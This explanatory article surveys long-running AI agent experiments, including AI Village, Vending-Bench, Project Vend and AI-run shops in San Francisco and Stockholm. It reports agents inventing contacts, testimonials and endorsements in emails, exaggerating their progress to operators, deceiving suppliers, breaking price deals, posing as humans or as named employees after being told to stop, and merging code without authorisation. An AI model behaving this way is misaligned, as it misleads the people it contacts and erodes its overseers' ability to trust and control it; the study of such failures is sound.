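The model can also miss when it clicks. It has to work out a button's coordinates from a screenshot, and if it places the button a few millimetres too low, the click lands on something else or on nothing. A direct interface usually returns an error message when a request is wrong, but after a missed click the model only gets another screenshot, perhaps identical to the last one. The screenshot often doesn't show whether the click missed, the page is slow or the site is broken.

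The Village's operators gave its Gemini agents two extra instructions to reduce these mistakes. The agents must look up an element's coordinates with a tool before clicking on it, and must never click and type in the same response, presumably because text typed after a missed click ends up in the wrong place. DeepSeek-V3.2, which can't read images, works through typed commands and a script for Gmail. The operators say it manages pretty well, though it sometimes has to ask another agent to click something.

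Agents have improved quickly at short computer tasks. According to Agent Community's newsletter *The Reliability Era Begins* (2026), scores on the OSWorld benchmark rose from 12% to 85%. But the best system completes only 20.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, which take people 1.6 hours.

### What the agents achieved in 2025

Each agent in the Village has a Linux computer, internet access, a Google account with email and documents, and a place in a group chat. Every 40 actions, the scaffold prompts the agent to write down what to keep, adds this to the agent's memory and starts a fresh context. When the memory gets too long, the agent has to condense it.

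The AI Village team set 16 goals for 19 models between April and December 2025, according to *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, a report by team member Tekofsky. Each goal lasted 20 to 80 hours. At first, four agents ran for two hours a day, and by the end of the year about ten ran for four or five hours a day.

| Goal | Could viewers write in the chat? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raise money for charity | Yes | $1,984 |
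| Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person | Yes | 23 people came to a park in San Francisco |
| Run competing merchandise stores | For part of the time | About $200 in sales |
| Run an experiment on human subjects | No | 39 participants, no control condition |
| Reduce global poverty | No | A website that checks eligibility for benefits |
| Write newsletters on Substack | No | The most popular gained 98 subscribers in a week |

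In the AI Village's early months, viewers used the chat to help agents that were stuck, send them on random quests and sometimes troll them. The Village's FAQ says the agents were then so bad at using computers and deciding what to do that they needed viewers' help.

The merchandise sales are harder to classify. Tekofsky lists them among the results achieved with the chat closed, but writes that the team closed it midway through the competition. According to the FAQ, viewers could post until August. People also helped outside the chat. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes in *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected* that a staff member supplied his own details for the identity checks. Claude Opus 4 won the competition with a profit of $126.

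Even with the chat closed, the agents had an unusual advantage because viewers of the project were often their customers and readers. The 98 subscribers to Claude Opus 4.5's newsletter show that an agent can set up a newsletter, write posts and answer comments, but they are little evidence of how many readers the newsletter would attract if nobody already knew about the Village.

The experiment was meant to test how an AI's personality affects people's trust in it. According to AI Digest's timeline of the Village, whose summaries a Claude model wrote, CAPTCHAs (puzzles that websites use to keep programs out) and platform errors hampered recruitment, so the agents got 39 of the 126 responses they needed. They then discovered that they had never implemented the experimental conditions, so even a full sample would have given them nothing to compare. The staff also had to stop the agents from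 misleading participants about payment and ethics approval.

The newer models did better over the year. In a chess tournament, Opus 4.5 completed 15 matches and Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 8. Opus 4.5 also made 18 exhibits for an online museum, while Sonnet made 8. Tekofsky cautions that the Village is not a controlled experiment. It contains one copy of each model, each with its own accumulated memory, so an agent's habits may come from the model or from something it wrote down months earlier.

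A different general-purpose scaffold would probably not have changed much. The Village's team ran a second Opus 4.5 for four months in a scaffold based on Claude Code and noticed no major difference in competence. A specialised scaffold could do much better on a particular task, as programs that help models play Pokémon have shown. Adding more agents also helped less than one might expect. In a few trials, one agent working alone was typically about as effective as the whole Village.

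### Misclicks mistaken for broken software

During the merchandise competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks unable to list a product because it kept clicking in the wrong place. It concluded that the software was broken and published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help". A person eventually had to talk it through the problem.

Gemini's memory made the problem worse. The agent logged each failure as a system error, so it began later sessions with a record that gave it reason to expect more. Tekofsky asks whether a fresh copy of Gemini would develop the same habit, but the project had only one copy of each model, too few to tell. Gemini's reports also led other agents to doubt their own computers.

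Other agents made the same mistake less dramatically. During a week of debates, they spent so much time documenting supposed bugs that a staff member repeatedly told them to get back to debating. According to AI Digest's summary, 48% of the reported bugs could not be reproduced, but the rest could, so some of the complaints were justified.

An agent's false belief about its tools can look like a lack of access. For about a year, the agents assumed they lacked permission to publish websites through GitHub Pages, a free hosting service. AI Digest's *Pick your own goal (agents bid 3.7 Sonnet farewell)* records that in early 2026 they found out anyone could turn it on.

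In June 2026 Gemini 2.5 Pro went further and wrote a "Hostile Environment Manifesto", claiming to have proof of an intelligent adversary operating through its system. The Village's team asked the other agents to help. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026), also a summary by a Claude model, describes how they persuaded it to run two simple tests before touching its firewall. One fetched a web page from the command line and the other simulated installing a program. Both worked, and Gemini retracted its theory. Fifteen agents came to help, and several typed into its terminal at the same time, which produced garbled commands such as "2kdir".

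AI Village's *Saving Gemini* reports that the breakthrough took nine minutes and that the correction was still in Gemini's memory a week later. But Gemini was no better at its assigned goals. It stopped blaming an adversary and went back to blaming bugs, while still misclicking. Correcting the belief helped by making Gemini willing to try again, but it didn't make its clicks more accurate.

### A contact list that never existed

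While the agents were planning the event in the park, OpenAI's o3 claimed that they had a list of 93 people to invite, but no such list existed. The other agents accepted the claim, and each lost more than eight of the goal's 48 hours as a result.

o3 also insisted that it had a phone and could call venues. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* offers a plausible explanation for some of these inventions. When o3 lacked a piece of information, it often made up a realistic placeholder. Asked to open a Twitter account, for instance, it got stuck and proposed an invented name and password. Its memory later kept the details without the fact that they were invented. The team checked the other agents for this habit and didn't find it in any of them.

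Repeated summarising tends to preserve conclusions but drop the doubts about them. In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, an outside observer's account of the Village, Kozobarich notes that agents often catch such mistakes within a session, because they can still compare a claim with the log of their actions. After several summaries, an agent may be left with only the claim "I checked the document thoroughly".

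The group chat can also make an error seem more credible, because when one agent repeats another's claim, the others see what looks like independent confirmation. Kozobarich writes that in one case, agents spent a day looking for a document they had hallucinated, and when people told them it didn't exist, they treated the correction as gaslighting. The long search and discussion in their logs showed only that they had looked for the document, not that it existed.

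A group of agents can also reject a true claim by consensus. In a game where some agents secretly played saboteurs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 admitted in the chat that it was one of them. Claude Opus 4.5 pointed this out, and Sonnet denied it. Another agent then produced the timestamped logs, but Sonnet insisted that the others were confusing its private memory with the chat. Some agents couldn't find the message, and Opus 4.5 apologised for spreading unverified information. The logs were accurate, but by the end of the day the group no longer trusted them.

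Sharing information sometimes helped. When the agents competed to complete as many online games as possible, they announced which games they were beating, and those that switched to these games scored higher than they would have alone. In repeat runs without shared information, agents stuck with the first game they tried. AI Digest's *Gemini 3 Pro* also describes an agent that tested other agents' claims and found that a website they had celebrated as finished was not online.

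### Three hundred emails

Over two weeks in late 2025, four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. The agents had made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. Most of the emails contained false claims.

The first batch promoted the benefits website. Only one charity, Heifer International, answered. Two of its representatives declined in separate replies to Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal showed the charity had reviewed the website. It told the other agents that Heifer had "validated" the website and that this counted as "social proof".

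The claim grew as the agents reused it. In later emails, Sonnet wrote that Heifer found the tool valuable, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had adopted it, and Opus 4.1 wrote that Heifer was deploying it around the world. Kozobarich quotes one email that said Heifer's teams were using the tool to check the eligibility of over 100 million people.

Opus 4.1 had the correct information in every prompt but didn't use it to question Sonnet's claim. Its memory file contained both the claim and the fact that Heifer had rejected the tool, so bad memory doesn't explain the mistake. In the second batch of emails, which promoted a daily puzzle game, most of the agents began accurately, but after five or ten emails they were inventing testimonials, player numbers and teachers who used the game in class. There was no ambiguous reply to misinterpret this time, so misreading one reply can't be the whole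 explanation either.

Other companies' models sent too few emails for a fair comparison. GPT-5 sent seven, with similar made-up claims, and Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven that AI Village judged truthful.

The agents exaggerated to their operators too. Opus 4 claimed to have completed more than 50 tests on a benchmark the agents had designed, but had done only a fraction of them. Opus 4.1 reported success at a tile-matching game in which it never matched a pair. According to the model-written summary on AI Digest's timeline, however, Opus 4.1 probably won the games contest by finishing that game, which is a good reason to be careful with those summaries.

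In November 2025 the team wrote that it had not seen an agent state in its reasoning that it intended to lie and then do so. It later reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases, about one in 1,700, in which an agent expressed an intention to make something up and then did. These included fake web addresses and reports of actions the agents had never taken.

That rate counts only cases where an agent openly stated in its reasoning that it was making something up. Most of the false claims in the emails came without such a statement. Before one agent invented its player numbers, for example, it wrote only "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance" in its reasoning. The team also read summaries of the reasoning, which may omit parts of the original. So the review is evidence that explicit plans to deceive were rare, but it doesn't measure how often the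 agents made false claims.

In December, when the goal was to perform acts of kindness, the Village's agents emailed unsolicited thank-you notes that some recipients regarded as spam. The programmer Rob Pike was furious about his. Willison (2026) recounts Pike's reaction and argues that such experiments need a person to approve actions that affect others. Because of such emails, the agents now have to submit the recipient and text for approval before they contact a stranger or post on a website meant for people. The team approves a message only if it should be of substantial value to the recipient.

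### Spreadsheets and early finishes

Some agents had working tools and correct information but didn't pursue the goal. The best-known cases were o3 and GPT-5, which at times spent weeks on spreadsheets instead. During the games contest, o3 spent the whole week searching its browser history for a spreadsheet. According to *Bot on earth?* in the Hindustan Times, GPT-5 made spreadsheets to track which agents were winning.

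An agent that drifted from its assignment could draw others with it. In November 2025 the agents were assigned to write blog posts, but *The Best Lack All Conviction*, a viewer's account, describes how most of the Village followed o3's lead and debugged software left over from October's poverty goal. Opus 4.5, which had just joined, mostly kept to the assignment, replying to its readers and writing its second post about the debugging.

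A project can also grow until nobody can carry it out. When the agents discussed how they might use a tool for asking people to do physical tasks, Opus 4 proposed an artwork visible from space and Gemini suggested a more feasible scavenger hunt. Within five minutes, the others had added time capsules buried around the world, environmental sensors, a story passed between continents and a schedule covering 24 time zones. o3 started a flowchart. Kozobarich observes that each addition made sense given the one before it. The agents later spent two days failing to share a working link to the project's form, until a person found the right address.

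Agents also failed in the opposite way, by stopping too soon. Tekofsky writes that even the agents of late 2025 often became less effective once they had done the most obvious tasks. For a fundraiser, those might be creating the donation page and announcing it. The agents then have to work out why no one is donating, and the goal doesn't specify the next step. After a series of short sessions with technical problems, Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly promised to make progress and then quit 80 minutes early. When one agent announced that it was finishing for the day, this could lead others to stop too, and the Village eventually added an automatic reminder for idle agents.

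The reminder resembles the message that kept the island's agents going. *OpenLife* (2026) reports something similar in agents that ran continuously outside the Village. They were almost entirely reactive at first, and they still started little on their own even as they responded more to each other. The team changed the agents' instructions in response.

The problem has changed form in newer models more than it has disappeared. By the end of 2025, GPT-5.2 had not shown o3's habit of abandoning goals for spreadsheets. But GPT-5.4, which joined later, fell into a new kind of busywork, repeatedly searching the Village's history to monitor what was going on.

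### Why better models raised less money

In spring 2026, AI Village repeated its first goal, raising money, with much more capable models and a similar number of hours. *More capable AI, less money raised* (AI Village, 2026) compares the two fundraisers.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | $1,984 | $510 |
| Charities | Helen Keller International, Malaria Consortium | Doctors Without Borders |
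| Viewers in the chat | Yes | No |
| Twitter followers | Hundreds, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Barely 10, for GPT-5.4 |
| Promotion | Twitter and direct outreach | Mostly to other AI agents |

The later agents produced more and better material, including several websites, a promotional video and a quiz, but raised about a quarter as much. The post's main explanation is that viewers had been the main donors in 2025, and fewer people were excited to watch in 2026. Viewers could no longer take part because the chat was closed, and an AI-run fundraiser was no longer a novelty.

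The agents also had trouble reaching new people, partly because their accounts were easy to lose. Reddit had banned o1 during the first fundraiser, and Twitter suspended Gemini 2.5 Pro's account in June 2025 after the agent accidentally tweeted its password while asking for technical help. In 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro had trouble getting posts accepted on the forums Hacker News and LessWrong because the writing didn't look human. Rules also barred the agents from contacting strangers. A more persuasive model might have written posts that the forums accepted, but it would have faced the same rules.

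Claude Sonnet 4.6 (bot) (2026) did post an appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose readers take a strong interest in charity, and recommended the campaign partly as an experiment in AI coordination. In early April, Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) (2026) posted an update there, celebrating a total of $65 from two donors and announcing that the agents had begun broadcasting the campaign's status in a machine-readable format to a network for AI agents.

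Restricted access doesn't explain that last choice. The agents had spent the previous week on social networks for other agents and stayed there, although those agents were unlikely to donate. On one small blogging platform, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. Kozobarich also found that the agents put more work into proving that the donation links and totals were genuine than into reaching potential donors. Trust was a reasonable concern, since a stranger might well hesitate to give money to an AI, but the proof could help only with people who had already seen the appeal.

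The total fell from $1,984 to $510 because the audience was smaller, the agents had less access, and they used their remaining access poorly. Two fundraisers are too few to tell how much each factor contributed. The drop doesn't show that the 2026 models were worse at raising money, because the viewers, charities, rules and novelty changed along with the models.

### How a note became a fear of "context collapse"

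Gemini 3.1 Pro also noticed that the discussions on the agent networks were largely agents repeating themselves, so it saved a strange note in its memory listing which threads to avoid. This was sensible, and better than what Opus was doing.

The agent's memory was then compacted. The rewritten version included a long list of threads that the agent had to avoid to prevent "context collapse within the simulation". The Village's team compared this with the earlier memory file and found only the practical note in the earlier one.

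Compaction usually causes trouble by leaving something out, but here the model replaced an ordinary reason with a dramatic one that nothing in the original supported. This probably had little immediate effect on the agent's behaviour, because it avoided the same threads either way. But the original reason would have allowed it to return if a thread became useful. An agent that reads about a danger to its own sanity has no such reason to go back, and it might also start avoiding other things that seem to carry the same danger.

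### The Village since July 2026

By mid-2026 the Village had grown to 27 agents running eight hours a day. Some now work on one goal for months. GPT-5.6 Terra joined on 9 July with the goal of maximising views on its YouTube channel. According to AI Digest's *GPT-5.6 Terra*, it published its first short video that day and has since performed 96,768 computer actions in 690 active hours.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, by then one of the oldest models in the Village, began writing serial fiction on 6 July, a goal that suited it better than running a shop. AI Digest's profile reports that it had passed 3,000 chapters by mid-October and then took a new novel from chapter 123 to chapter 567 in about three days. Its poetry collection reached more than 4,400 poems in early November.

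Much of this depended on another agent. Gemini's command line was broken, so it pasted chapters into the chat, where Claude Opus 4.8 formatted them, corrected contradictions in the plot and renamed chapters whose titles Gemini had already used. One poem was rewritten at least 23 times. A Claude model wrote the profile, which may affect how much credit Claude gets. The arrangement did get the work published. The goal didn't define when a novel was finished, and Claude eventually declared one complete at about chapter 377.

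On 11 November Gemini joined a group project to take a census of the world's AI agents and show them on a live map. In its new, much narrower role, it was supposed to merge changes into the project's code only when another agent explicitly authorised it. Instead, it merged changes nobody had assigned to it and approved one after checking three of twelve items. GPT-6 Astra told it several times to stop, and each time it promised to comply. Later it acted on a command to publish addressed to a different agent.

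It also tested the map as a user would and reported that the search box and filters were "completely broken". When the others questioned this, it admitted that its testing method was at fault.

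## 2025 to 2026: agents put in charge of shops and a café

Running a shop is an open-ended goal, but profit gives a rough measure of success. The AI Village used this measure briefly in its merchandise contest. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI systems for safety, has used it for much longer, first in a simulation and then in office vending machines, a shop and a café.

### A simulated vending machine

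*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each agent $500 and a simulated vending machine with twelve slots and a running cost of $2 a day. The agent had to find products, order them from wholesalers by email, stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Each job is easy, but the paper tested whether an agent could keep doing them all for months of simulated time.

The agent could search the web, read and send email, and check its storage and bank balance. For physical work, it gave instructions to a second agent, which stood in for a human helper. Each tool call moved the simulated clock forward five minutes to five hours, and one tool skipped to the next morning. GPT-4o wrote the wholesalers' replies using real information about the companies. A formula calculated daily sales from the price, weekday, month, weather and variety of products. The effect of price depended on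 each product's elasticity, the percentage change in sales for a 1% change in price. With an elasticity of −2, charging 10% above the normal price cuts sales by about 20%.

A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent failed to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. Most runs used about 25 million tokens. The scaffold gave the model only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, plus tools for saving and searching notes. The score was the agent's net worth at the end, counting cash and unsold stock at its wholesale price. For comparison, one person with no experience of the task did it for five hours using the same tools.

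| | Average net worth ($) | Worst run ($) | Days until sales stopped | Days until the 30,000 tokens were full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2,218 | 476 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | 907 | 369 | 86 | 52 |
| One person, one run | 844 | 844 | 67 (end of run) | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 594 | 439 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | 582 | 421 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 572 | 476 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 373 | 264 | 8 | 32 |
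| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 338 | 157 | 50 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 335 | 266 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 274 | 274 | 25 | 111 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average was more than twice the person's result, but only three of its five runs made any money. In its best run, it tracked the average daily sales of each product and noticed that weekends were busier, which the person had missed. o3-mini narrowly beat the person, partly because its runs were longer, averaging about 107 simulated days compared with the person's 67. The person earned more per day, $5.14 compared with roughly $3.80.

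### A late delivery and a report to the FBI

Most of the collapses began with a small mistake about deliveries. The agent assumed that goods had arrived by the morning of the delivery date in a wholesaler's email, and told its helper to stock them. When the goods came later that day, the helper reported an error. A person would probably have tried again that afternoon.

In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared a system failure and decided to close the business. When its account kept being charged the $2 fee, it reported a financial crime to the FBI. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money, cut its deadline for legal action from 30 days to one second, and demanded $30,926.50. In o3-mini's worst run, the model wrote sentences about using its tools instead of making tool calls for about 1,300 messages. The scaffold contributed to that failure, because it replied each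 time with the same general reminder to use tools and didn't point out that the format was wrong.

Backlund and Petersson checked whether the collapses happened when the model's memory filled up. They found a correlation of only 0.167 between the last two columns of the table and concluded that growing inputs couldn't be the whole explanation. But the correlation is 0.81 without Gemini 2.0 Pro, whose average and worst results are identical, which suggests that the table includes only one run of it.

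The conclusion is probably still right, for other reasons. On average, Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its memory was full, while Haiku stopped 24 days before its memory filled. The limit of 30,000 tokens was also well below what any of the models could read, and GPT-4o mini did better with 10,000 tokens than with 60,000. The high correlation among the other eight models may arise partly because an agent that stops using tools keeps writing messages while the simulated clock stands still, which fills its memory within a few simulated days. Forgetting could still be a cause, because the scaffold dropped the oldest messages once the memory was full, and an agent could then lose track of an order unless it checked its notes. Sonnet wrote a long summary every day but never read one back.

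### Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs later released a harder version of the test. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, each run lasts a simulated year and includes hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and customers demanding refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. In February 2026 Futurism reported scores of just over $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6 and just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro. By late July Claude Opus 5 led with $11,181.87, according to TechFeed.

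The best agent turned $500 into more than $11,000, which requires months of consistent work that the 2025 agents rarely managed. But Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000, more than five times as much.

The score also depends on how ruthless a model is. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but earned less. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 went back to deception, telling a supplier about a cheaper competing offer that didn't exist. It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock. In the Arena, where several agents run competing machines, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Sol finished first with about $7,400,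 ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000.

*AutoVend* (2026) points out that a final balance reveals little about why an agent did well or badly. The benchmark extends the simulation to several vending sites and measures the work at each separately. Other researchers have built similar tests around supermarkets and online stores.

### Project Vend

In early 2025 Andon Labs and Anthropic set up a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it under the nickname Claudius.

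According to Anthropic, Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace chat program. It looked for suppliers on the real web, but its email tool couldn't send real messages. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge and, without telling Claudius, played the wholesaler. So the experiment tested Claudius's decisions about a real shop but not its ability to open accounts or make purchases.

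Claudius lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, and Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid and for a while told customers to send money to an account it had made up. When an employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense in a shop where almost all the customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

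From 31 March to 1 April 2025, Claudius also claimed to be a person. It invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist, then promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. It returned to normal after inventing a meeting at which security staff explained its behaviour as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which the partners changed almost everything at once.

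| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4, later 4.5 |
| Customer records | The agent's own notes | A customer database |
| Purchase cost of stock | Not always visible | Always visible |
| Research | Web search | Better search and a web browser |
| Payment | Claudius gave customers payment details | Payment links, so that Claudius could collect money before ordering |
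| Agents | Claudius | Claudius, a "CEO" named Seymour Cash, and Clothius for merchandise |
| Machines | One, in San Francisco | Two in San Francisco, one each in New York and London |

Loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic says one of the most effective changes was a simple rule in the prompt. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius now had to research the price and delivery time before giving the customer a quote. Prices and waiting times went up, but they were realistic.

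The CEO, Seymour Cash, was less useful. After its arrival, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Seymour Cash approved Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled that of store credits. This is unsurprising, because it ran on the same model as Claudius and had the same tendency to please. The two agents sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". Clothius did better, probably because it had a separate job.

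Some of the improvement came from changes unrelated to the agents. Anthropic's staff had grown tired of haggling, and some tungsten cubes became profitable after Andon Labs bought a laser machine to engrave them. With so many changes, the results can't show how much the newer models contributed.

The agents were also still easy to fool. Claudius and Seymour Cash were ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price until an employee told them that a US law of 1958 forbids it. Claudius offered another employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, though it had no authority to hire anyone and the wage was below California's minimum. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal took over a machine and manipulated the agent into giving away all its stock, as Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recounts.

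Claudius never had full control of the money, because Anthropic withheld a payment interface so that a person would check every purchase. Work was divided in the same way elsewhere. By August 2025, agents managed seven machines in the offices of AI companies and could pay Andon Labs a fee to place orders and stock shelves for them, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025).

### Andon Market

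Andon Market opened on 10 April 2026 in Cow Hollow, a fashionable part of San Francisco. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent named Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). The company told Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, to open a shop and make a profit.

Luna did much more of the work than Claudius had. It designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which relays a Bloomberg report, says that Luna found painters on Yelp, instructed them by phone and paid them. Luna also interviewed job applicants and did not always tell them that it was an AI. It told one applicant that it had no face after she apologised for being unable to see it.

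Andon Labs signed the lease, obtained the permits and legally employs the staff. Two sales assistants, paid $22 to $24 an hour, opened the shop, stacked the shelves and watched for thieves, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), which draws on a New York Times account. If Luna cancels a shift, people at Andon Labs handle the pay.

Luna's judgement was uneven. It kept ordering candles. It bought 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff toilet, then put them on sale in the shop. Its scheduling mistakes closed the shop for several days. The shelves had no price labels, so customers had to pick up a telephone and ask Luna for prices.

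Within two weeks of the shop's opening, Luna was forecasting a profit in three months, which the founders called unlikely in KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna also calculated that the shop needed to make about $500 a day to break even. Rent is about $247 a day and one assistant working eight hours costs about $184, for a total of $431. The $500 might just cover these costs if it means profit on goods sold, but it is far too low if it means sales. If stock costs half its selling price, the shop would need sales of about $860 a day to pay for rent and one assistant.

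By September Luna's balance had fallen from $100,000 to $60,000, according to an SFGate report of a visit that Slashdot quotes, and revenue was far below the cost of the model's tokens. The $40,000 drop probably understates the loss. Five months' rent is $37,500, which leaves only $2,500 for wages, stock, renovation and tokens, and sales were too low to cover the rest. Andon Labs was presumably paying some of the costs itself.

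### A dismissal and a forgotten policy

In August 2026 Luna dismissed an employee for the first time, after the employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training but did nothing further. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed and carried out the recommendation.

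This looks like memory blindness. The policy was in storage, but apparently nothing in Luna's context prompted it to look the policy up when the employee came in late. A scaffold could easily fix this by loading the staff rules whenever Luna receives an attendance record. Petersson, one of Andon Labs' founders, said a human boss would probably have dismissed the employee much sooner.

The staff also correct Luna in small ways. A clerk named Felix told IEEE Spectrum, as quoted by Slashdot, that it was "almost like I'm running the store". He sometimes ignored Luna's requests to check the back room to avoid leaving the shop floor unattended. Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover for a coaster in photos of the floor and asked him to pick it up. Still, he called Luna a decent manager and liked its flexibility about time off.

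### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026. The company found the premises, then handed the lease and some starting capital to an agent named Mona (Nova News, *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*, citing AFP). Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini, planned the menu and ordered supplies, while human baristas made and served the coffee. The agent also hired the staff by advertising the job, reading CVs, interviewing applicants by phone and making offers (Fortune, 2026). Andon Labs was again the legal employer.

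Early sales were good for an experiment. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports revenue of 44,000 Swedish kronor in the first two weeks, or about 3,100 a day. *Meet Mona*, a later Associated Press report in Daily Sabah, puts total sales at more than $5,700, but less than $5,000 remained of a budget of over $21,000. Most of the money had gone on setting up the café, so the smaller balance doesn't mean Mona was losing that much by running it.

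Mona made several poor purchases. According to Andon Labs' account, quoted in Willison (2026), it ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes were spoiling too quickly, Mona ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas displayed its strangest purchases to customers on a shelf they named the "Hall of Shame". Business Today (2026) reports that Mona also ordered 3,000 disposable gloves and large quantities of toilet paper.

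By November the customers had mostly gone. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the model's tokens cost at least as much as the café took in. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* says that Gemini lost $6,000 before Andon Labs replaced it with a GPT model. The new model evidently hasn't made the café profitable.

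### Which mistakes a better model would avoid

Mona may have ordered the eggs because nobody had given it a list of the kitchen equipment, so it had no reason to rule out boiled eggs. But it showed poor judgement when it proposed putting the eggs in the high-speed oven even after the staff had explained the problem, and when it planned to make fresh sandwiches with canned tomatoes. A better model would probably avoid both mistakes. A procedure like Claudius's might also work, for example by making the agent check each order against the menu, the equipment and the amount already in stock.

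Perishable food makes such mistakes more expensive. Andon Market can sell leftover candles next month, but a café has to throw away old tomatoes. Even a perfect manager would waste some food, because the number of customers changes from day to day. If customers arrive independently and average ten a day, the daily number typically varies by about three (the square root of ten), or roughly 30%. With an average of 100 a day, it typically varies by only 10%. A quiet café like this one therefore has to waste a larger share of its food or run out more often than a busier one.

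PYMNTS lists mistimed orders among the mistakes that cost the café money. If a bakery needs orders by the afternoon for the next morning, for example, an email sent in the evening leaves the café without bread. Mona's 30-minute work cycles were frequent enough to meet a daily deadline, provided its context showed that the deadline was approaching. A reminder tool like the one Claudius received in the second phase may help as much as a better model.

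### Identity, employment and hands

A better model would not give an agent a legal identity. In Sweden, many banks, companies and public authorities ask people to sign in or sign documents with BankID, an electronic identity that banks issue to individuals with a Swedish personal identity number. An agent can fill in a form and prepare the attachments, but a person has to complete any step that requires BankID, and the agent has to wait for them however quickly it finishes the rest.

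An agent might also try to get around the obstacle. PYMNTS reports that Mona emailed the alcohol licensing office under the names of Andon Labs employees, reasoning that officials would answer a human name faster. After Andon Labs told it to stop, it did so again under another employee's name. This may be partly because the instruction had dropped out of Mona's context, or because Mona took it to apply only to the names it had already used. But a more capable model might still deceive people. Claude Fable 5, which was newer than the models in either shop, lied to suppliers in the simulation.

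The agents' power to employ people was similarly limited. Luna and Mona could choose whom to hire, but a company had to sign the contracts and guarantee the wages. Stan argues that this arrangement provides much of the safety, because no worker's livelihood depends on the agent's judgement alone. It also makes the agents look more capable than they are, since Andon Labs deals with the consequences when Luna makes a mistake with a shift or a dismissal.

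Better models wouldn't remove the need for people to carry boxes and make coffee either, at least until robots can do it. An agent can't buy a legal identity, but it can buy this kind of help, and both agents did so without much trouble. The help is expensive for a shop with a handful of customers, which has to pay for an assistant all day as well as for the model. The owner of a very small shop can often save money by serving customers personally, while Luna needs a paid person even to unlock the door.

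### The missing human manager

The agents' share of the blame for the losses is hard to judge because Andon Labs had no human-managed shop for comparison. People chose both locations. SFGate describes Andon Market's street as good for passing trade but found the shop empty on a sunny afternoon, so Luna's choice of stock may well have been a problem. The café's entrance is so easy to miss that Business Today's visitor walked past it twice. A better sign might help, and Mona could order one, but a good human manager might have refused the premises.

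Novelty probably distorted the early figures too. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice from the shop's thirteenth day, claims that revenue was growing and the shop had started a book club, but acknowledges that novelty brings people in only once. The café's sales by November are consistent with that.

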